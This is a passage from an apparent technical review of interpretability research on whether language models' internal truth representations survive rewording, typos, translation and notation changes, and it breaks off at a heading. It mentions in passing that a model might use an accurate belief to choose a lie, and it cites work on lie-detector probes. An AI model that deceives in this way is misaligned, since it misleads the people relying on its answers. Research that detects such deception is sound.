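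*Representation Learning* (2012), a review that predates today's language models, recommends disentangling the factors that shape the input, so that each can vary separately, and discarding as little information as practical. Its reason is that designers seldom know in advance which features later tasks will need. Case A is disentangled in this sense, with truth on one axis and wording on another.

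There is evidence of such a separation in Llama 2-7B. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state at the last token of a prompt asking for the Italian translation of the German word for "book". They copied it into a prompt asking for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". When they copied the state in the first dozen layers, the model still favoured the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16, it favoured the Italian word for "lemon", and at later layers, the Italian word for "book". So at layers 12 to 16, the state carried the output language but not yet the concept.

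In a second experiment, they replaced the model's internal states for the word to be translated with an average for the same concept across several languages. Translation improved, which suggests that the model can represent a concept separately from the language expressing it. If the two were inseparable, averaging should have made translation worse. The tests used single words for simple concepts, so they don't show that the meaning of a whole sentence is as separable from its language.

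A fairer requirement is that the same method of reading truth should give the same result for every wording, however much the states otherwise differ. Case A meets this requirement, and case B nearly does with the joint probe.

### Which failures count against a belief

Philosophers have set out related requirements for saying that a model believes something. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

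- Accuracy: what a probe or other decoder reads from the representation should be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings should be logically consistent and should not change when a sentence is rephrased. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: the same decoding method should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
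- Use: the model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation.

Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe tracks truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in a dataset. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe on common facts and found that its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences. Coherence is not enough either, since a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" could be just as coherent as one that tracks "this is true". Perfect coherence is also too much to expect. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in language models and proposes measuring how far they depart from it.

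Displacement alone violates none of the four requirements. In case A, the same decoder is equally accurate on both wordings, and the model uses the state in the same way.

Loss of separability violates the accuracy requirement on the reworded statements, and usually the coherence requirement too. In case C, assuming independent noise, the best probe would classify a statement and its rewording the same way only about 58% of the time. But Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only where the model should have a true belief, so failure on a sentence too garbled to understand wouldn't violate the accuracy requirement.

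Failed transfer is harder to classify. A probe's readings are incoherent if it fails on a rewording of the same claims, and they lack uniformity if it fails on a new subject, but in either case the fault may lie in the probe. In case B, the old probe's outputs match on only half of the statements, while the joint probe's match on about 86%. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this by treating uniformity as relative to the available methods, so a better decoder could reveal a uniform representation that simpler ones missed.

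This allowance could make uniformity too easy to satisfy. A decoder might first identify a sentence's format or topic and then apply a separate probe for each. Herrmann and Levinstein partly rule this out, since they would count a truth direction that flips between topics as a different decoding scheme. But they would accept a method that reads different sentences at different layers, if a theory predicted where to look. To distinguish a general method from a collection of separate probes, researchers can test the decoder on wordings and topics that were not used to build it, where only the general method should work.

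A change in how a model uses a representation violates the use requirement only if the representation stops guiding the output as a belief would. If a rewording leads a model to lie, its answer changes, but it may still rely on an accurate belief to choose the lie. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about deception, and add that nobody yet understands language models' overall computation well enough to test for use across all kinds of tasks.

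They look for beliefs inside models partly because models' behaviour in 2024 seemed too limited to reveal any. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) instead tests whether models act consistently with the beliefs attributed to them. Its tasks include screening for kidney disease, playing the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It concludes that belief is a useful concept for predicting what highly capable models do in such settings. A model could act consistently on its beliefs across many wordings even if it had no single truth direction and no linear probe transferred between those wordings.

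## Which layers encode wording, notation and meaning

Each layer revises the states it receives, so those states can reflect wording more at some depths and meaning more at others. Two wordings of a claim enter the first layer as different tokens, and the last layers prepare tokens for output. If a model represents meaning largely apart from wording, the layers in between are the natural place to look.

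### Meaning in the middle layers

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu et al., 2024) proposes that models convert different kinds of input, such as English text, Chinese text and sums, into shared representations in which inputs with the same meaning lie close together. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines knowledge from sight, hearing and other senses.

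Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last-token states of a sentence and its translation. The raw similarities were high, but unrelated sentences can have similar states too. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second numbers are opposites. They therefore subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other. The remaining similarity was highest in the middle layers.

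They also applied the unembedding step to the intermediate states of Llama 3 while it processed Chinese text. In the early layers, neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation scored better than chance. Between about layer 17 and layer 31, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. In Baichuan 2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, English text produced states closer to Chinese words than to English ones. BLOOM, which had a more even mixture of training languages, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, but its states there were still more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences.

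Arithmetic gave a similar result. The state for "5+3" was closer to the state for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. This evidence is limited because sums with equal values also tend to contain numbers of similar size. Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Wu and colleagues altered the shared states using one kind of input, such as English words, the model's output for other kinds of input changed in the way they predicted.

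Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried to isolate the part of a state that carries meaning. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that is far larger than most in this research. They used about 2,000 English sentences of up to ten words, such as "We must carefully observe the rules". Each had an English paraphrase ("The rules must be followed with care") and translations into six other languages. Averaging the states of the six translations should keep what they share and cancel much of what is specific to each language.

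They then removed from each English sentence the part of its state that lay along this average:

new state = x − ((x · t) / (t · t)) t

Here x is the sentence's state, t is the average of its translations, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, as a probe does to score a state. If x is (3, 1) and t is (1, 1), the formula subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which has no component in the direction of t.

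Acevedo and colleagues checked whether sentences that were close neighbours also had paraphrases that were close neighbours. The score is 1 when the nearest neighbours always match and 0 when the two arrangements are unrelated. It was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. Removing the translation average lowered the score strongly, mostly in the middle layers, while removing an unrelated sentence's average lowered it less.

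Considerable similarity remained after Acevedo and colleagues removed the translation average. They compared each sentence with all the paraphrases and counted how often the right one was among the three closest. At the best layer, this happened for 85% of the sentences before any removal, 66% after removing the translation average, and 83% after removing an unrelated average. Guessing would succeed about 0.15% of the time, so most of the information that identifies a paraphrase survived. Some of it may be shared vocabulary. "Rules" and "must" appear in both English versions of the example, and an average over other languages would not capture the English words. Some meaning may also remain because the method removes only one direction per sentence, and meaning may occupy several.

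### Grammar and program syntax

The middle layers of DeepSeek-V3 gain information about meaning without losing a sentence's grammatical pattern. Acevedo and colleagues paired sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". When they represented each sentence by joining the states of its last six tokens end to end, the neighbour score for these pairs stayed above 0.7 at every layer.

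Grammar and meaning are partly separable. A linear classifier could name a sentence's grammatical pattern 85% of the time at its best layer. Removing the translation average left that figure unchanged, while removing the average of sentences with the same pattern cut it to 10%. Removing the grammatical average also raised the success rate in the retrieval test from 85% to 90%, which suggests that grammar had interfered with matching meanings. But it lowered the neighbour score for paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, so grammar and meaning are not fully independent. Together, the two averages accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the states in the middle layers.

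Program code offers a stricter test, because researchers can run two versions of a program to check that they do the same thing. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) replaced variable names with random strings and kept only the programs that still passed their tests. They also compared solutions to the same problem in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. In both comparisons, the models' internal states for matching programs were most alike, or nearly so, at layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These are raw cosine similarities, without Wu and colleagues' correction for unrelated pairs, so some of the similarity may be common to all code.

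Yin and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify each token's role in the program's syntax, such as part of a loop or a function definition. The probes' accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest at layer 9 of the smaller model and layer 36 of the larger one, and then rose again. They call the ranges of layers where similarity is high and the probes identify syntax poorly "concept layers".

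Later layers can't restore information that the concept layers have lost, so the later rise in accuracy means that the syntax must still be present in the concept layers. It is either in a form that a linear probe can't detect or at another token's position.

The models also depend on components that are specific to one form, such as a single programming language. Yin and colleagues switched off 315 neurons (single units within the layers) that mattered mainly for the language Go. The share of Go problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved within three attempts fell from 34.8% to 4.3%, while the share of Python problems fell only from 46.3% to 44.5%. When they switched off random neurons instead, the model still solved 32.9% of the Go problems.

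### One problem in fifteen notations

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, found that internal states clustered by notation rather than by problem. One might expect the reverse if the middle layers represent meaning in a shared way. The team generated logic circuits with 12 to 16 gates, such as AND and NOT, and asked how many outputs would change if one input were flipped. They wrote every problem in 15 notations, including ordinary English, Boolean expressions, nested brackets and a matrix of connections.

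For each version of each problem, they averaged Qwen3-32B's hidden states over all the tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in these averages lay between notations, and how much lay between problems written in the same notation. They also computed a silhouette score:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

For a given state, a is its average distance from the other states in its own group, and b is its average distance from the states in the nearest other group. Scores close to 1 indicate tight, well-separated groups. Several projects use this score on hidden states. *LASA* (2026) computes it at each layer, grouping the states first by language and then by meaning. Yang and colleagues group the states only by notation.

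| Layer of Qwen3-32B | Variance between notations | Variance within notations | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (token vectors) | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.944 |
| 32 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.943 |
| 64 (last) | 96.8% | 3.2% | 0.931 |

At layers 16 and 48, both measures were at least 0.82. Notation therefore dominates at every sampled layer, although the share left for content is more than twice as large at layer 32 as at layer 0.

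Yang and colleagues conclude that the model never merges the notations, and that the way a problem is written limits the model's use of what it knows. The variance figures show that notation displaces the model's states, but states can be displaced without losing content, as in case A of the toy model. Suppose three problems have states of 1, 2 and 5 in one notation and 101, 102 and 105 in another. Notation accounts for 99.9% of the variance, yet subtracting each notation's average makes the two sets identical, so no information about the problems has been lost. Researchers could find out whether Qwen3-32B's states are like this by removing each notation's average and checking whether the same problems line up, or by training a probe on some notations and testing it on the rest, but Yang and colleagues did neither.

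The same example shows why their result is compatible with those of Acevedo and colleagues. Each problem has the same nearest neighbour in both notations. The neighbour score depends only on such rankings, so shifting every paraphrase by the same amount would not change it. The correction Wu and colleagues made for unrelated sentences also discounts much of what all sentences in one language have in common. Middle layers can therefore arrange problems by meaning within each notation while keeping the notations far apart.

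The choice of states also favours notation. At each position in a prompt, the last layer's state is used to predict the next token, which is often a bracket in one notation and an arrow or a digit in another. Averaging the states over the prompt gives these predictions a large influence. Prompt length also varied, from about 250 tokens for Boolean expressions to almost 2,000 for matrices, and the printed examples begin by naming their notation.

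Qwen3-32B's answers provide direct evidence that much of the content survives a change of notation. It solved at least 88% of the problems in each of six notations, even though all six formed separate clusters. Its accuracy was 100% with Boolean expressions but only 12.5% with a notation that traces signals through the circuit step by step. The printed example of the trace gives the values entering each gate without showing where they come from, so a reader can't reliably work out what would happen if an input changed. Another notation uses "N" for three kinds of gate and gives no way to tell two of them apart. Some of the 15 versions therefore don't preserve the meaning of the problem, and their low scores may reflect missing information in the prompt rather than the change in form.

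### The same text in different tokens

A much smaller change is to keep every character of a prompt and alter only how it is split into tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues did with single words. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, did this to programming problems, giving each token a 50% chance of being selected for a new split. They measured how far the changes moved the state at the prompt's last token in OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose saved versions from different stages of training are available.

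The average displacement, which is the shift common to all the unusual splits, and the variance between those splits both shrank greatly during training without reaching zero. Typos, tested for comparison, showed a similar pattern. OLMo-2-7B normally receives each text in only one standard split, so its training did not directly teach it that other splits are equivalent.

The last layer was an exception, since the average displacement there grew during training. But in Jain and colleagues' numbering, this layer differs from the one before it only by a normalisation, which rescales each state to a standard size and multiplies each number by a learned weight. Rescaling alone can increase distances. For example, the states (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3) are about 0.14 apart, but doubling both, so that each has a length of 1, increases the distance to about 0.28. The growth at the last layer may therefore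 reflect the scale of the states more than how the model processes unusual tokens. This is also a reason not to assume that the last layer is typical of the whole model.

A second experiment tested whether the model could still recover a text's content when the text was split into unusual tokens. Jain and colleagues gave the model a passage in unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in standard tokens, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Their measure was surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Average surprisal per token fell from about 2.5 without the first copy to about 0.06 with it, equivalent to a rise in probability from 8% to 94%. The prompt stated that the two texts were identical, but the model could use this hint only if it could recover the words from their unusual pieces.

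Even when a model recovers nearly all of a text from unusual tokens, it can write a different program than it would from the standard ones. The more tokens Jain and colleagues split, the more often the instruction-trained version of OLMo-2-7B failed at the programming problems, though it solved a few only when the tokens were unusual. The gap between standard and unusual tokens was small for Qwen3-8B and larger for the Gemma and Pythia models tested.

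### Information at punctuation marks

Many of these studies use averages, which can hide differences between tokens. The state at a punctuation mark, for example, can hold information about the words before it. Marks and Tegmark found this at the end of statements in LLaMA-2-13B. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested how much GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model rely on the states at full stops and question marks. They first trained the models to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to short puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

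One test replaced the states at the punctuation marks with zeros, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, those states were necessary. A second test kept only the punctuation states at each layer and replaced all the others with zeros. If accuracy stayed high, the punctuation states were sufficient. They were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of the DeepSeek model's 24 layers, and none of Gemma's. In three of Gemma's layers, they were sufficient but not necessary.

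The question mark's position may explain some of the effect in GPT-2. It comes at the end of these puzzles, where a model of this kind normally forms its answer. By the later layers, the answer may already be at that position, so the state there would be sufficient whatever the token was. Setting states to zero also gives the model inputs unlike any in its training, so a sharp drop in accuracy can exaggerate how much the model depends on the information in those states.

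Swapping states between two puzzles avoids this second problem. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop with one from a different puzzle, then asked a question that only the other puzzle could answer. In the DeepSeek model, the answer matched the other puzzle about 60% of the time when they made the swap at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was very small in Gemma. In GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model, swapping the states at the words of the first sentence had a large effect in the earliest layers, but the effect dropped sharply by layer 4. This suggests that information about the sentence moves from its words to its full stop.

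In models that work this way, deleting a sentence's full stop could change where the model stores information about the sentence, even if the meaning stays the same. A probe trained on states at full stops would then have to read a different token, and its accuracy could fall even though the information was still present. The results for Gemma suggest that this risk varies considerably between models.

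## Whether true and false statements stay separable when reworded

A probe's failure on a reworded statement is hard to interpret if changing the punctuation can move information about the statement from one token to another. Haller and colleagues removed one source of doubt by training new probes for each kind of rewording. True and false statements still became harder to tell apart as the text became less like ordinary writing. They concluded that language models have "shallow" knowledge, tied to the phrasings in their training data.

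The experiment covers ten open models and more than 2,000 probes. It provides good evidence that one hidden state usually became less informative, but much weaker evidence that the models' knowledge itself is fragile, especially for the largest model.

### Statements, edits and readers

The ten models were four from Meta's Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion parameters), two of Google's Gemma 3 models, and four OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The True-False dataset contains simple claims about subjects such as cities and animals. Haller and colleagues made further statements from three question sets by joining each question to one of its possible answers. OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MMLU covers school and professional subjects.

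The statements were altered in five ways. Typos changed, removed or added one to five characters at random positions. Punctuation noise put a stray mark after every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters, so "The capital of Latvia is Riga" could become "The capita,l of Latvi.a is Riga". The other three alterations were negation, which reverses a statement's truth value, the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Riga, the capital of Latvia is"), and translation into French and Spanish by a translation model.

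Two of the three methods for detecting truth were probes on the state at a statement's final token. One was linear. The other was a small neural network, which can separate classes that no single direction separates. The third method, P(True), uses the model's own answer. After six solved examples, the prompt presents the statement and asks whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is A's share of the probability given to the two letters:

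P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Each altered version of a dataset had its own probes, so the AUC measures separability instead of transfer. But Haller and colleagues did reuse the layer. They tried up to six, picked the one that worked best on the original statements, and used it for the altered versions too.

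### Perplexity

To put all the edits on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text's tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. The average surprisal is about 1.39, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

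Most developers don't release their training data, so researchers can't directly check how closely a statement resembles it. Haller and colleagues used perplexity as a proxy, assuming that a model gives low probabilities to text unlike its training data. For each model and dataset, they fitted a straight line relating the AUC on each version to that version's average perplexity. They took a steeper downward slope as a sign of a less robust representation.

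### The decline in AUC

For Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. The slopes were −0.43 for the non-linear probe, −0.46 for the linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). The table gives the non-linear probe's slopes for nine of the models. It omits the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, which Haller and colleagues excluded from their comparison of model sizes because its AUC was only 0.59 before any edit and had little room to fall.

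| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU (11 topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
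| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

Nearly all the slopes are negative, so the decline occurs across models and sets of facts. The Gemma models are a partial exception. Their slopes on MMLU are positive, but the standard errors are at least as large as the slopes. With the linear probe, their slopes are almost all 0.00. Gemma's states may be more stable, or its linear probes may have worked too poorly from the start to get much worse. A very wide range of perplexities would also make the slope close to zero even if AUC fell.

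Negation and translation did not fit the general pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Negation barely changed the perplexity or the probes' AUC, although P(True) became less accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann reported that a probe failed on negated sentences, but that probe had not been retrained. Translation also barely changed the perplexity, but it clearly lowered the AUC.

Haller and colleagues also repeated the test on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The AUC was higher on these questions but fell at a similar rate. The slope was −0.67 for the non-linear probe, compared with −0.53 on all the questions, and −0.67 for P(True), compared with −0.59. The researchers infer that a correct answer does not guarantee a robust representation.

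However, the study selected its questions using the model's answers to the original wording. The model may have got many of the altered versions wrong, in which case its answers and hidden states would have deteriorated together. The test therefore doesn't show that hidden states deteriorate while answers stay correct.

### Four assumptions

The conclusion that the models' knowledge is brittle, and that some models' knowledge is more brittle than others', depends on four assumptions:

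- The edits preserve the meaning of a statement, or reverse it cleanly in the case of negation.
- Perplexity measures how far a statement is from the training data.
- Slopes are comparable across models, datasets and topics.
- If a retrained probe can't separate true from false at the final token, the model has lost the distinction.

Each of these studies has weaknesses. Some of the objections below draw on later experiments. Others come only from the studies' design and published figures, and no published replication appears to have tested them.

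### Damage to the names

Random typos can destroy the information that makes a statement true or false. In "The capital of Latvia is Riga", 10 of the 29 characters belong to the two names. If every position is equally likely, one typo has about a 34% chance of landing in a name, and with five typos the chance that at least one does is about 88%. Many misspelled names are still recognisable, but changing one letter turns Iran into Iraq, which could make a true statement false.

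Haller and colleagues did not protect the names, and they don't report checking whether a reader could still judge the altered statements. Suppose a model has perfect knowledge, but typos make 40% of the statements impossible to judge, and a probe separates the rest perfectly. If the probe gives all the unjudgeable statements the same middling score, its AUC is 0.92. If it scores each of them at random as clearly true or clearly false, its AUC is 0.80. The decline would then come from the input, not from a loss of knowledge in the model. Errors in the machine translations could have a similar effect.

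A safer method is to damage only the words around the answer. Garg and Beck (2026) did this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* with five models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They left the answer options intact in multiple-choice questions and the answer within the passage intact in reading tests. Accuracy still fell steadily as they damaged more of the text. Scrambling letters inside words reduced accuracy less than deleting words or replacing them with function words such as "the". Models can therefore fail even when the answer itself is undamaged, although the unprotected words may contain information needed to find it.

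Lost information can't fully explain the decline that Haller and colleagues measured. Punctuation noise removes no letters, and Yoda's word order keeps the same words, so a person could usually still judge whether the statements are true. Yet the probe's AUC on the True-False dataset fell roughly in step with rising perplexity for these edits, as it did for typos. That part of the decline points to a weakness in how the model processes the text.

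### Perplexity and unfamiliar text

Because the OLMo models' training data is public, Haller and colleagues could check their perplexity results by counting how often each six-token sequence in the statements occurred in that data. Across what appear to be twelve versions of True-False, the counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. When they used the counts instead of perplexity, the AUC still fell as the text became rarer.

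These checks support using perplexity as a rough measure of unfamiliarity, but they don't show that unfamiliarity causes the decline. Typos make a sentence less like the training data and its words harder to identify, and either change could lower the AUC. Separating the two requires sentences that are unusual but undamaged, and Yoda's word order is the only edit of this kind in the study. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that uncommon natural phrasing would be a more realistic test, but they did not try it because such paraphrases are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

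The translation results are also hard to reconcile with their explanation. If separability depended mainly on resemblance to the training data, translating a statement into French should have reduced it only slightly when the French sentence had ordinary perplexity. Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers of several models represent translations similarly, but two sentences can have similar representations overall even if the part that distinguishes true from false is weaker in one of them.

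Perplexity can also be high because the content is unfamiliar, not just the wording. A plain, correctly spelled sentence about an obscure village may have high perplexity only because the model can't predict the village's name. Unfamiliar content can make a model's truth judgements less stable even in an ordinary sentence. An experiment could separate the effects of content and wording by replacing well-known places with obscure or invented ones in a fixed sentence template, then changing the template while keeping the places the same.

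### What the slopes compare

The results for individual MMLU topics at first seem to show that rewording makes true and false statements harder to separate in familiar subjects than in unfamiliar ones. The table gives some of the figures for Llama 3.1 8B with the non-linear probe.

| MMLU topic | Average perplexity | Original AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 4.99 | 0.77 | −2.25 |
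| High school world history | 8.50 | 0.83 | −2.04 |
| Marketing | 15.44 | 0.91 | −0.79 |
| Sociology | 16.03 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| Electrical engineering | 19.29 | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| College mathematics | 6.53 | 0.52 | −0.19 |

The four topics with the steepest slopes, medicine and three kinds of history, all have an average perplexity below 9. Haller and colleagues conclude that more training text on a subject would do little by itself to make a model's knowledge of it robust. They mention electrical engineering as a topic that starts further from the training data but may be more robust. However, its AUC starts at 0.64, so it has little room to fall. They excluded Llama 3.2 1B from the comparison of model sizes for the same reason. College mathematics has a shallow slope, but its AUC starts almost at chance, so the slope is not evidence of robustness.

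Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a slope such as −5.30 cannot occur if both variables were standardised within each comparison. In a regression with one predictor, standardising both variables makes the slope equal to the correlation, which cannot be below −1. The size of a slope may therefore depend on how widely perplexity varies.

For example, suppose the AUC falls by 0.10 on two datasets, while average perplexity rises from 20 to 120 on the first and from 10 to 30 on the second. The slopes of AUC against perplexity are −0.001 and −0.005, so the second dataset appears five times as fragile even though the AUC fell by the same amount on both. Something like this may have happened with the history topics, whose statements start with low perplexity and are roughly ten times as long as those in sociology. A single typo changes the average perplexity of a long text less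 than that of a short one.

The same doubt applies to comparisons between models. Larger models usually predict text better, so their perplexities may cover a narrower range, which would make their slopes steeper. It would be better to compare models by how much their AUC falls between the original and each altered version.

### Information outside the final token

Even a retrained probe can't detect information at another token or in a layer that it doesn't read.

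A typo disturbs the states near it the most. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured this in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key in prompts of 100 to 300 words. At the misspelled token, the hidden state rotated by an average of 43° to 56°, while its length hardly changed. In Llama, the rotation fell to less than 15% of its original size after about ten tokens, and the other two models showed a similar decay.

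The statements in True-False are so short that a typo will often fall within ten tokens of the end, where it can matter a lot. For example, when David and colleagues changed the last word of "What is the capital of France?" to "Crance", the state at the end of the user's message rotated by 44°, more than the average angle of 35° between the states of different prompts. But Llama 3.1 8B still identified the mistake and answered that the capital of France is Paris.

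If rewording only rotates the direction that separates true from false statements, a retrained probe can still separate them, but its accuracy can depend on which token it reads. David and colleagues studied a probe that detects malicious requests and loses accuracy on misspelled text. They recovered much of the lost accuracy by training the probe on misspelled text, and nearly all of it by training and reading the probe a few tokens later.

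Truth probes are also sensitive to the choice of token. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) took an existing probe that read the final token of a statement and moved it to the marker that ends the speaker's turn. The probe's score rose from 0.63 to 0.90 on a test with personas that contradict the facts, but fell from 0.98 to 0.92 on one of the paper's control tests. The experiment did not use misspelled statements, but it shows that a probe can score low at the final token and high one step later.

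Garg and Beck patched states from a clean prompt into a damaged one to trace how models recover from damaged text. In early layers, patching changed the correct answer's score most at the damaged words. In later layers, it had more effect at undamaged words, and eventually at the position where the model produces its answer. This shift happened at different depths in different tasks.

This pattern suggests that repair takes several layers and token positions. A layer that works well for clean statements may therefore be too early for misspelled ones, because the repaired information has not yet reached the final token. Haller and colleagues chose the layer using the original statements, which may have put the altered ones at a disadvantage. This is only a possible explanation, because patching doesn't measure truth directly.

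Probing the final token of a bare statement also may not reveal whether the model judges the statement true, because the model is predicting what comes next and hasn't been asked for a judgement. After a statement full of stray punctuation, the most likely continuation may be more stray punctuation. P(True) avoids this problem by prompting the model to judge the statement. Some of the probe's original success may also come from words that correlate with truth or falsehood, which typos could destroy without affecting any representation of truth.

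### The largest model

Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest example of why these objections matter. It had the highest AUC of the Llama models on unaltered statements, at 0.98, but on altered statements the performance of both probes declined more steeply for it than for any other model, on every dataset. P(True), however, generally became more robust as model size increased. On True-False, its slope was −0.71 for the model with 3 billion parameters, −0.64 for the one with 8 billion and −0.37 for the one with 70 billion.

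A narrow range of perplexities could make every slope for the 70B model steeper, but it can't explain why the probe and P(True) disagree, because both methods should have the same perplexities within one model and dataset. If the AUCs are also on the same scale, the ratio of the two slopes doesn't depend on the units of perplexity. The table shows the non-linear probe's AUC loss as a multiple of P(True)'s.

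| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| True-False | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| MMLU | 0.9 | 5.8 |

In the 8B model, the probe lost no more than P(True) on any dataset, but in the 70B model it lost more on all four. The same reversal occurred with the linear probe, which lost 1.6 to 3.6 times as much as P(True) in the 70B model.

The 70B model therefore answered questions about altered statements using information that the probes could not detect. That information must have survived in the text and been present in the model's hidden states. Neither damaged names nor lost knowledge can explain why the probes declined more than P(True) did.

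The choice of layers may explain this. For all but the smallest model, Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. These cover the second half of the 8B model, which has 32 layers. In the 70B model, which has 80, they tested four layers between 20% and 35% of the way through, then none until about 90%.

That stretch could be where the model completes its repairs. Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond specifically to typos in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They found many in the middle layers of every model and think these neurons use the wider context to work out the intended word. In the Gemma 2 models, these neurons at about 20% to 40% of the depth were more active when the model overcame the typo. A probe at this depth in Llama 3.1 70B could be reading the state before the repair is complete, but Tsuji and colleagues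 did not test a model of that size, so this is unknown.

The probes for the 70B model were also harder to train. Its hidden states have 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the 8B model's, but the probes were trained on the same number of statements. With more weights to fit, a probe can more easily learn chance patterns in its training examples, and noisy text may make this worse. Haller and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, with no penalty on large weights.

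Other evidence from models' answers is more consistent with P(True) than with the probes. When Tsuji and colleagues put up to 16 typos in a prompt, the larger models kept more of their accuracy than the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues found that the more capable models they tested also handled paraphrases better. Rewording still affects larger models, but their answers show little of the sharp deterioration that the probes suggest.

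For the 8B model, the case for a real loss of knowledge is stronger because P(True) declined at least as steeply as the non-linear probe. Typos in names could still have lowered both. A useful test would be to keep all names spelled correctly and train a probe on the state at the end of the P(True) prompt, just before the model answers. If that probe could separate true from false misspelled statements where the original probe could not, the model would still have the knowledge. If neither could, Haller and colleagues would have much better evidence that it had been lost.

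### Without retraining

The decline can be much sharper when researchers do not retrain the probe. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied five kinds of model, including Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning on wrong answers. An "honesty direction" fitted on the original TruthfulQA questions had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on questions of that kind. On paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59, not far above chance (0.5).

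The extent of the rewording made almost no difference. For Llama, the AUC was 0.587 when the paraphrase replaced individual words, 0.593 when it changed the sentence structure, and 0.579 when it translated the question into another language and back. If the direction tracked honesty but gradually became less accurate as the wording changed, the mildest paraphrases should have lowered the AUC least. The direction may instead have depended on some feature of the original questions that all three kinds of paraphrase removed. A new probe might still have separated the paraphrased examples.

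## Whether one truth direction works across wordings and contexts

Haller and colleagues had labelled examples of every kind of rewording, so they could train a new probe for each. Checking a model's statements more generally requires training one probe and applying it to text unlike its training data. This works only if the model's representations of true and false statements differ along roughly the same direction everywhere, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether they do.

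### Negated statements

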